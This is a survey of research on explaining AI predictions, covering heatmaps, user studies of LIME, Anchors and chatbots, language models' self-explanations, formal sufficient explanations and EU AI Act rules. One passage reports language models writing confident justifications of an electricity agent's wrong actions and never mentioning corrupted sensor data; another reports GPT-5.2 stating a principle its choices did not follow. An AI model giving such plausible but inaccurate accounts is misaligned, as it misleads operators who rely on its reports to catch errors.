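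Two images can have the same gradient heatmap but get different predictions. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might compute the score 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5 and return class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. The image (1,0) scores 1.5 and gets class 1, and the image (0,1) scores −1.5 and gets class 0. The gradient is (2, −1) for both, so their heatmaps are identical. To work out the score, a reader would need the image and the constant, −0.5, as well as the gradient.

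Heatmaps can also fail to distinguish between classes for a single picture. In an early and well-known example, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". Rudin objects to the habit of showing only the map for the correct class, which looks convincing because the viewer doesn't see that the flute map highlights the same dog.

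In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often heatmaps for different classes highlight the same pixels. For each picture that a network had classified correctly, they made one heatmap for the most likely class and one for the second most likely. They calculated what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A heatmap method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their pixels.

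Five established methods, each applied to four networks trained on ImageNet, passed in only ten of the 20 combinations. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used, passed only for DenseNet. All five methods passed for DenseNet, but four of them failed when Williamson and colleagues took the heatmaps from a different layer of that network. Whether a heatmap distinguished between two classes therefore depended on the choice of layer, which a viewer would not see.

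Some overlap is expected because the two most likely classes are often similar. If they are two breeds of terrier, for example, the same dog is evidence for both. Williamson and colleagues accept that heatmaps should differ less for related classes than for unrelated ones, but their test treats all pairs of classes alike. It also compares heatmaps for two classes on one picture, so it doesn't measure how often two pictures with the same heatmap get different classes.

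Their own method, CASE, removes from a class's gradient whatever that class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with it. CASE passed for all four networks. On most networks, blacking out the pixels CASE highlighted lowered the network's confidence about as much as blacking out those highlighted by the other methods. On VGG, the pixels highlighted by two older methods, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, had a significantly larger effect, so the pixels that distinguish a class from the classes it is confused with are not always the ones that most affect the network's confidence.

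These overlaps arose in ordinary photographs, but people can also deliberately construct pictures that change the predicted class and leave the heatmap almost unchanged.

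## What readers infer about nearby cases

A counterexample does harm when a reader assumes the explanation applies to it. Solver tests and precision counts can't measure how often readers do this, because they only compare explanations with models. Some researchers have therefore shown people an explanation of one prediction and asked them what the model would predict for a different input.

### Predicting a model's output from LIME and Anchors

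Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used models for tabular data, one predicting income and the other reoffending. The students first looked at ten predictions without explanations and guessed the model's output for ten random test inputs. They then saw one explanation and guessed ten more outputs, and did the same after a second explanation. Two further tasks used a system that answers questions about a picture, with 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after.

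The students were supposed to guess only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, precision is the share of their guesses that were correct.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Share attempted | Seconds per guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| | one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| | one from Anchors | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
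| | two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| | two from Anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Reoffending | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| | one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| | one from Anchors | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| | two from LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| | two from Anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| | one from LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| | one from Anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
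| Picture 2 | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| | one from LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| | one from Anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

With Anchors, the students guessed faster and were nearly always right, but they attempted far fewer inputs. The share of all questions on which they were confident and wrong, calculated by multiplying the share attempted by the error rate, was roughly 15% without explanations, 30% with LIME and 2% with Anchors. The LIME result shows most clearly how an explanation can do harm, because it led the students to guess more often without making their guesses more accurate.

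LIME did as well as Anchors or better in some conditions. After one explanation of the reoffending model, LIME users were as precise as Anchors users and attempted predictions on more than twice as many inputs. After two explanations of the income model, LIME users were slightly more precise. Yet 24 of the 26 students said they would be more precise with Anchors, and the two who chose LIME had been more precise with Anchors.

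Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to uncertainty about which inputs LIME's lists apply to. In a simulation with tabular data, a user who applied every LIME explanation to every test input would have been right only 66% to 81% of the time.

The study provides less evidence about counterexamples. The test inputs were random, and rules with a precision of 95% have few exceptions among such inputs, so the students would rarely have seen one. They may also have relied on more than the rules. In the simulation, the average rule for the income data covered only about a tenth of the test inputs, but students who had seen one rule attempted predictions for 43%. Finally, students could answer "I don't know", an option that a bank's letter does not offer.

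### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied people without training in machine learning. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before, and showed them a model's score for Alex, a fictional applicant for a higher credit limit. Each participant saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

- Feature importance, computed with SHAP, showed how much each feature had raised or lowered Alex's score.
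- A counterfactual explanation showed the smallest changes that would give Alex a better score.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, participants had to answer four questions using only what it contained: which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if its value rose, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four.

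Participants mostly understood what an explanation contained, but they rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Instead, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation mattered most to the original score. Four assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, its size and sign also showed how to change it. All nine judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves.

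All nine also applied the trends in Alex's curves to other applicants. This can fail even when the curves are correct, because each curve describes only one input. For the classifier "x1 or x2", the curve for x1 has a step at the input (1,0) but is flat at (1,1), where x2 = 1 is enough for class 1. Someone who had seen only the first curve would wrongly expect x1 to matter at the second input.

Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations on one screen, so that the screen contained the answer to every question. This did not reliably correct participants' misunderstandings. They tended to settle on one explanation they found intuitive, and treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. One participant had wrongly inferred the ranking of features from the ICE curves. When the feature importance chart seemed to match that ranking, the participant took this as proof that the curves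 could show importance.

A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. It gave participants the right information without telling them why their earlier inference was wrong. One participant read about feature importance and still insisted on using the ICE curves to find it.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to help when a user asks something that the current explanation can't answer. It first tells the user why the explanation can't answer the question, then shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, in six groups of 51 to 54. Each person saw either feature importance or ICE curves, and had either no chatbot, one that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, or the full Navigator. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

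All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognized this.

| Help during practice | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Only a short note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
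| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people drew an unsupported conclusion from the ICE curves about five times in six. The Navigator helped a lot, but its users still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. Their accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance, so they had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

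People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of their improvement over the first group may come from practice. Practice can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, because people used them for similar lengths of time. The published percentages combine all six unanswerable questions, only two of which were about other applicants, so they measure unsupported inference in general, not only cases where people extended an explanation to another person.

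Among people who saw feature importance, those whose chatbot only pointed out limits also rated the same explanation as less detailed than those without a chatbot did. An institution that wants its explanations to seem complete therefore has little incentive to mention their limits.

### From a stated reason to the next answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. To test what readers infer from these explanations, researchers measure counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The researchers then ask the model the changed question and check the prediction.

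In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 is asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answers "yes", because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answers "no". The paper calls the share of correct predictions an explanation's precision, and leaves out questions for which the reader can't infer an answer:

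> precision = (changed questions where the reader's expectation matches the model's answer) / (changed questions where the reader has an expectation)

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, had a precision of about 80%. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so readers could not tell which ones were misleading from how convincing they sounded.

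This test resembles a search for counterexamples, but a reason in words doesn't specify exactly which inputs it covers, whereas a condition like "aged 30–45 with an income of 50K–70K" is either true or false of an applicant. For example, a model might answer that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. People in the study were divided on whether this reason also covers the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, because it suggests that the model compares average lifespans. Others disagreed, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

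To reduce such disagreement, the researchers asked people whether the reason logically implies an answer, and allowed them to use common sense. Agreement was still only moderate for factual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For questions about which of two replies people prefer, kappa was 0.27.

Readers use common-sense knowledge to infer what an explanation implies about nearby cases, and a model may not have learned the same facts. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, but only to someone who knows that pigs are omnivores. Asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, a model that wrongly classifies them as herbivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the reader would count this answer as a counterexample.

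A solver can't search for counterexamples under these conditions, because it needs a definite test of what an explanation covers. Researchers instead have to choose a sample of changed questions and report how often readers predict correctly. The result depends on the questions and the readers, and a sample can miss failures.

Language models add another source of uncertainty because they may answer the same question differently each time. To account for this, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 responses to each version of a question. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Its parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses. Although both results are frequencies, they support the explanation that the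 names misled the model.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

A reader may predict the next answer correctly without using the stated reason. To find out what the reason adds, one has to compare predictions made with and without it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out. Let x be the original question, y the model's answer, e its reason and x′ the changed question. A predictor P makes two guesses:

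> without the reason: P(x, y, x′)
>
> with the reason: P(x, y, e, x′)

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. They chose 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and changed each in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the seven versions, and the other four followed fixed patterns, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds". The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The explanation is useful if the second prediction is correct more often than the first.

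| Changed question | Correct without the reason | Correct with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "most" or "some" exchanged | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. That is about 14 of the 700 predictions (100 for each type of question), which could be chance. On these figures, the self-explanations mainly made people surer of their predictions, although Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations help people predict a model's behavior.

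The type of question affected how well people predicted answers far more than the reason did. Even when shown the reason, people predicted 84% of answers correctly for one type of question but only 40% for questions that reversed an assumption, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The volunteers also wrote down how they reached each guess, which helps explain the small gain. Reasons helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. They added little when the two questions were so similar that the volunteers already expected the same answer, and they left the volunteers uncertain when the changed question altered a condition the reason didn't mention.

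Some reasons turned correct guesses into wrong ones. Hong and Roth describe people who first guessed correctly with a simple rule, such as assuming the answer would stay the same, then changed their minds because of a plausible detail in the reason. In one example, GPT-4's reason compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer. The overall gain of two points is net of such losses, so the reasons may have changed many more guesses than that figure reflects.

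### Self-explanations that help on average

A larger study, which used language models in place of human readers, reached a more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer to the first.

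Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest improvement possible:

> gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. All 18 models' explanations helped on average, though for some combinations of model and dataset they didn't help or were misleading overall. The average gain was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

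A model's explanations seem to reflect some knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from other developers' models that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points but was still 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

In about 7% of cases, explanations from the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the smallest open models, Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 15% and 13%. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

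The stated principle covers both versions of the dilemma, so the second version is a counterexample in much the same way as Bessie's loan. Readers of the explanation would also not suspect that the pedestrians' sex had affected the choice. In the income data, however, the misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, and were not especially associated with race or sex.

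A 30% gain is compatible with a 7% failure rate because the gain is an average. The explanations will help someone predict thousands of answers more accurately overall, but a reader relying on a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the 7%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

The result may not hold for people either. Hong and Roth also gave their test to language models, and the reasons helped the models far more than they helped the volunteers. On the questions that people had also judged, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

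*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether an explanation reflects a model's real decision process are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because asking a model to explain itself may influence its decision. This problem affects claims about what happens inside the model more than claims about prediction. An explanation that helps someone anticipate the model's next answer is useful to them even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the first one.

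Reading a model's internal signals directly has not solved the problem so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a real conversation and a proposed change to the user's prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter a particular behaviour. They then let it consult one of three tools that translate internal signals into descriptions or answers. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. One tool's descriptions, like a list of influential features, were often relevant but didn't show what would happen if something changed. They nearly always mentioned both the feature that would change and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

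Training was more successful. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments, the models got better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, including in settings outside the training data. Training them to write explanations had mixed results.

### Explaining an agent's actions in electricity supply

Operators may soon have to judge explanations in real time. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied a program that estimates demand on the German electricity grid and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a version of Gemini) received the program's estimates and its action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator.

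The test used 20 wrong actions for each model. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the program's planning had ranked an action in the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models cited correct figures but presented the action as cautious, as a way to smooth demand, or as a response to the forecast.

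Such an explanation does little to help an operator tell right actions from wrong ones, because it would have been almost as likely if the action had been wrong. Suppose 10% of the program's actions are wrong, and the language model justifies all the right ones and 80% to 95% of the wrong ones. After reading a justification, the operator should still put the chance that the action is wrong at 8.2% to 9.5%.

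In a second test, Raval and colleagues fed the program demand readings that were 600 megawatts off for ten steps. The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned a problem with the readings. At one step, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", a description that would have fitted a real rise in demand just as well.

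The instructions probably contributed to these results. Raval and colleagues asked the language model why the program had chosen its action, which presupposes a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They defend this wording as realistic but did not try a neutral one. They have no record of how they selected the 20 cases, which all come from a period of about eight days. The faulty readings were all the same size, and the researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected them.

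The study did not test any operators. Raval and colleagues assume that a fluent but wrong explanation would mislead its reader, and cite older research in which operators accepted incorrect automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. It is unknown whether trained staff under time pressure would accept these particular explanations. Raval and colleagues suggest that even a study in which about ten participants try to pick out the explanations based on faulty data would show whether their assumption holds.

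## What an explanation can justify in safety-critical use

People use explanations to justify what they do next. A doctor may act on a diagnosis because the reasons look sound, a bank may cite the reasons for a rejection to defend it in court, and a manufacturer may use explanations to argue that a system is ready for service. Whether a counterexample undermines the justification depends on what the explanation was supposed to establish.

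### The argument from counterexamples

Suppose an institution gives reasons R for a decision c. The argument against it has four steps:

1. To justify c by R is to claim that R settles the matter, so that any input of which R is true would get c.
2. R is also true of another input.
3. The model gives that input a different class.
4. So R does not settle the matter, and R alone does not justify c.

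The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone with access to the model can check steps 2 and 3 by running the second input. An institution that disagrees with the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1.

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin and explains that the patient has a bacterial throat infection. The next patient has the same infection but is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribes a different drug. The four steps would imply that the infection did not justify the first prescription, which is absurd. Everyday reasons leave out conditions that speaker and listener both take for granted, such as the absence of an allergy.

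On this view, the doctor claims only that R settles the decision under normal conditions N:

> for every x in F: if R is true of x, and x meets N, then κ(x) = c

A counterexample that violates N is then harmless. This works for the doctor because the patient can find out what N contains, either from the leaflet, which lists allergies, or from another doctor, who would name much the same exceptions.

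With a learned model, N can be anything that training happened to produce. It may be a sensible condition such as having no debts, an accident of the data, or something unlawful, as when Alice's bank accepted men who rent. A person who receives only R can't tell which of these N is, or whether their own case meets it. The defence also becomes empty if "normal" means "an input for which the model predicts c", because any reasons would then settle the prediction. N therefore has to be stated without reference to the model's output.

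The reply about partial reasons therefore succeeds against step 1, but when someone produces a counterexample, the institution still has to name a difference between the two cases and defend it as a reason for treating them differently. If Clive's bank names debts, he can check his debts and argue about whether they should matter. If the bank can't name a difference, or names one it would not defend in public, the original reasons did not justify the decision. A solver can help identify where the two inputs differ, but it can't establish that a difference justifies treating the cases differently.

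An institution that offers partial reasons should therefore state four things with them:

- how strong the claim is: whether the reasons settle the prediction, settle it in a certain share of cases, or only influenced it
- which inputs the claim is about, such as every input the system accepts, or last year's applicants
- what the known exceptions have in common
- what the claim rests on, which may be a proof, a sample of a certain size or a language model's own account

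This need not make a letter much longer. The bank could have told Clive that it declined 96% of last year's applicants in his age and income range, and that most of the exceptions had no debts.

### A proof about the model proves nothing about the patient

Suppose the reasons do settle the prediction, and a solver has proved it. The prediction can still be wrong.

An invented hospital model diagnoses pneumonia from three yes-or-no features: a shadow on the chest X-ray, a fever, and whether the picture came from a portable X-ray machine. It computes a score and predicts pneumonia if the score is at least 3:

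> score = 2·shadow + 1·fever + 4·portable

The portable machine has the largest weight because staff at the training hospital took it to patients who were too ill to leave their beds, and most of those patients had pneumonia.

Nora has healthy lungs but a broken hip. She can't walk to the X-ray department, so a nurse brings the portable machine. Her X-ray shows no shadow and she has no fever, but her score is 4 and the model predicts pneumonia. "The picture came from a portable machine" is a sufficient explanation, because it makes the score at least 4 whatever the other two features are. It is also her only abductive explanation. It has no counterexample and needs no repair, even though the prediction is wrong.

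A proof that an explanation is sufficient concerns only the model, so it can't show that the prediction is correct. The prediction c for a patient with input v is correct when it equals the patient's true condition, y(v), which the proof doesn't involve. To conclude that a prediction of pneumonia is probably correct, the hospital also needs evidence from patients that those X-rayed with the portable machine usually have pneumonia. Suppose its records contain 200 such patients, of whom 30 had pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia for all 200, so the explanation has a precision of 100%, but only 15% of the predictions are correct.

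Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, make the same distinction for loans. They point out that why the system denied someone credit is a different question from why that person is not creditworthy, and that even experienced data scientists have trouble separating the two. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that a successful explanation needs an accurate prediction as well as a faithful explainer and a user who understands it. In their terms, Nora's explanation is misleading because the model got her diagnosis wrong.

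The proof is still useful to Nora, because her doctor can see from it that the machine alone produced the diagnosis, which any doctor would recognize as a fault. Omar's case is more dangerous. He has a shadow and a fever, and his picture also came from the portable machine. His diagnosis has two abductive explanations, "portable machine" and "shadow and fever", since a shadow and a fever add up to 3 on their own. If the system displays the second, his doctor sees a proven and medically sensible reason, with no sign of the fault that caused Nora's misdiagnosis. Omar's contrastive explanations would reveal the fault, because both include the machine, one with the shadow and the other with the fever.

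### Four uses of an explanation

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: getting people to accept a system, justifying its decisions, revealing faulty reasoning in a particular case, improving the model, and learning in the longer term. A counterexample affects some of these purposes more than others. The table compares four uses that matter for safety.

| Use | Does a counterexample defeat it? | Which guarantee would help? |
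|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | No. It gives the developer a concrete input to investigate. | A complete search for counterexamples, and a check on whether a suspect feature occurs in any explanation |
| Accepting or overriding one output | Yes, if the user treats the reasons as settling the output. | Sufficiency for every input the system accepts, together with measured accuracy among the covered cases |
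| Contesting a decision | It defeats the institution's claim that its stated reasons were enough. For the person affected, it is evidence. | A full list of contrastive explanations, or proof that a protected feature occurs in none |
| Assuring a system before deployment | A counterexample to one explanation decides little. A counterexample to a safety requirement is decisive. | Proof that the requirement holds throughout the range of operation |

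An incomplete lead can still help a developer who is debugging. If LIME lists the portable machine among the important features for Nora, the developer can change that feature, watch the prediction change and look into the training data, without assuming that the list is sufficient. The main risk is wasted effort. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that includes "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it, and a developer could spend days investigating it.

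Someone who must accept or override an output needs to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. The content of a proven explanation can help, but only if the reader knows enough to judge it. Its existence can't help, because wrong predictions from a fixed list of features have proven explanations too. Nora's doctor knows that a machine doesn't cause pneumonia, but few people could say whether 300 cited pixels are good grounds for a diagnosis. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow wrong advice just because its explanation doesn't conflict with what the doctor already believes. A sufficient explanation doesn't prevent this, and Omar's explanation shows how it might happen.

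An institution can choose which of several true explanations to give a person who contests its decision. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved if she had a higher income, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for a smaller loan. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Proving that the explanation it gives is sufficient would not stop it from leaving out the other one. The applicant needs to know whether her sex occurs in any explanation of the decision. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for decision trees, but for classifiers written as certain logical formulas, the problem is at least as hard as finding a shortest explanation.

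A short explanation can be better for a loan applicant than a long one. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, the bank lists the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have changed its decision. But a bank has a reason to withhold exact figures, because telling an applicant "with an income above $3,000 you would have been approved" reveals its threshold.

Assurance before deployment concerns every input a system might receive, and even many explanations of single cases cover few of them. If an explanation fixes 20 of a model's 30 yes-or-no features, it covers 1,024 of about a billion possible inputs. Ten thousand such explanations cover at most 1% of those inputs, and they establish only what the model predicts there, not that its predictions are correct.

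It is more useful to start from a requirement. For example, doctors might decide that a model must never recommend sending a patient home if the patient's blood oxygen is below 85%:

> for every x in F: if oxygen(x) < 85%, then κ(x) ≠ "send home"

This requirement has nearly the same form as the condition for a sufficient explanation, and the same solver can check it. If the solver finds a counterexample, the model fails the requirement. Doctors chose the condition in the requirement for medical reasons, whereas an algorithm derives an explanation from whatever the model has learned. The approach works less well for images, because nobody can write "there is another aircraft on the runway" as a condition on pixels.

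### Proofs, readable models or tests

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue by elimination that formal explanations, which have a mathematical guarantee, are the only viable option in high-risk situations. Heuristic methods give explanations with counterexamples, and models that people regard as readable give explanations with unnecessary parts. They add that a deployed system's training data may be unavailable or out of date, which is a problem for methods that sample from that data.

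In the lecture slides *Logic-Based Explainability in AI*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls the correctness of explanations "paramount" for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, and lists accident prevention among the reasons. Correctness here means that the explanation is true of the model, a standard Nora's explanation would meet.

Anyone who argues that only formal explanations are acceptable also has to address two limits that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede. In 2022 the methods could not yet handle neural networks, and the explanations can be too long for people to take in. Explaining one prediction of a small image network can still take more than an hour. If only formal explanations are acceptable and nobody can compute them for a certain model, one can either refuse to use the model or stop requiring explanations of individual cases.

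Rudin recommends the first course for high-stakes decisions. She argues that institutions should use readable models, such as small decision trees and short lists of rules, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her first argument is that an explanation that matched a black box completely would be as complicated as the black box, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong objection to methods that imitate the whole model, but it doesn't apply to abductive explanations. "Gives milk" can be short and still hold for every animal it covers because it doesn't have to cover the others. Rudin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features. If so, there is little to gain from using a model that needs a solver to explain it.

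Marques-Silva replies with a tree from a paper that Rudin herself co-wrote. It classifies finished games of noughts and crosses by asking which squares hold a cross. One path to class 1, a win for X, runs through five conditions:

- no cross in the centre
- no cross in the top left corner
- a cross in the bottom right corner
- no cross in the bottom left corner
- a cross in the top right corner

Only the two crosses matter, because with those fixed, the tree returns class 1 for all eight combinations of the other three squares. Five of the tree's eight paths contain unnecessary conditions. The number of unnecessary conditions in a path can grow without limit, since a tree for "x1 or x2 or … or xₘ" can have a path with m conditions where one would be enough. Marques-Silva concludes that decision trees are not interpretable under any definition that links interpretability to brevity.

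That conclusion is too strong for safety purposes. Even a path with unnecessary conditions is sufficient for the prediction, so the bank in the loan story could not have given Bessie and Clive the same path as an explanation. Unnecessary conditions can still do harm, because a rejected applicant who reads five conditions may spend a year changing one that made no difference. But the deletion algorithm quickly removes such conditions, so an institution can follow Rudin in choosing a readable model and Marques-Silva in shortening its explanations. Their disagreement matters most where no readable model is accurate enough, as with many kinds of images.

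The same tree also shows that neither side's explanations guarantee that the prediction is correct. Suppose O has filled the left column and won, while X holds the two right-hand corners and the top middle square. The tree wrongly predicts a win for X, and "a cross in both right-hand corners" is a flawless explanation of that prediction. The tree was correct on about 83% of its training data. Its readability helps here, because anyone who knows the game can see that two crosses don't make a line.

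The second course is to give up explanations of single cases and rely on testing and monitoring. Supporters can point out that safety depends on how often a system errs and whether anyone catches the errors, and that tests measure both directly. Doctors already prescribe some drugs based on clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. In Nora's hospital, comparing error rates for the portable and fixed machines would have revealed the fault without any explanation.

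But somebody would have had to think of making that comparison, and an explanation that names the machine is a good reason to make it. Tests also become impractical when errors must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, one needs about 3,000 test cases without an error. Aviation's conventional limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Monitoring can catch problems that tests miss, but only after some errors have occurred, and only if somebody eventually learns the right answers. Telling a patient or applicant that a system is 97% accurate also doesn't explain why it decided as it did in their case.

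Explanations and tests can be more useful together than separately. A sufficient explanation identifies a group of inputs that the model treats alike, and records of past cases show how often that treatment was right. For Nora, the explanation identifies the 200 patients, and the records provide the figure of 15%. Her doctor could not have got that figure from the proof or from the model's overall accuracy.

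### What laws and regulators ask for

The main European rules and two prominent pieces of sector guidance call for some form of explanation or transparency, but none requires a sufficient explanation.

The EU's AI Act addresses this in two places. One is Article 13, which covers the information that providers of high-risk systems owe to deployers, the organizations that use them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Sufficiently" here refers to a degree of transparency, not to logical sufficiency. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that affect it, but they must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 13 is therefore closer to the testing approach than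 to either of the others.

Counterexamples could still be relevant because the instructions must be "correct". If a provider told a hospital in the instructions that the displayed reasons determine the output, a single counterexample would make them incorrect. The provider can avoid this by describing the reasons as influential features, which is a weaker claim and, for a heuristic method, an honest one.

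According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A list of main elements need not be sufficient for the decision. It would arguably have to include Alice's sex because her sex was a main element, not because the bank's explanation had a counterexample.

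*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself does not include this requirement. If courts adopted it, counterexamples could become important, because an applicant who can cite a similar person who got the opposite result has a much stronger case.

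Article 86 leaves out much of what people usually call safety-critical use. It covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. If the pneumonia model is one of these systems, Nora has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

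The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

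It did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them apply only from December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Under the amended Act, a system on the market before the new dates comes under the rules for high-risk systems only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On this wording, a private bank that keeps an unchanged scoring model may owe its customers no explanation under Article 86.

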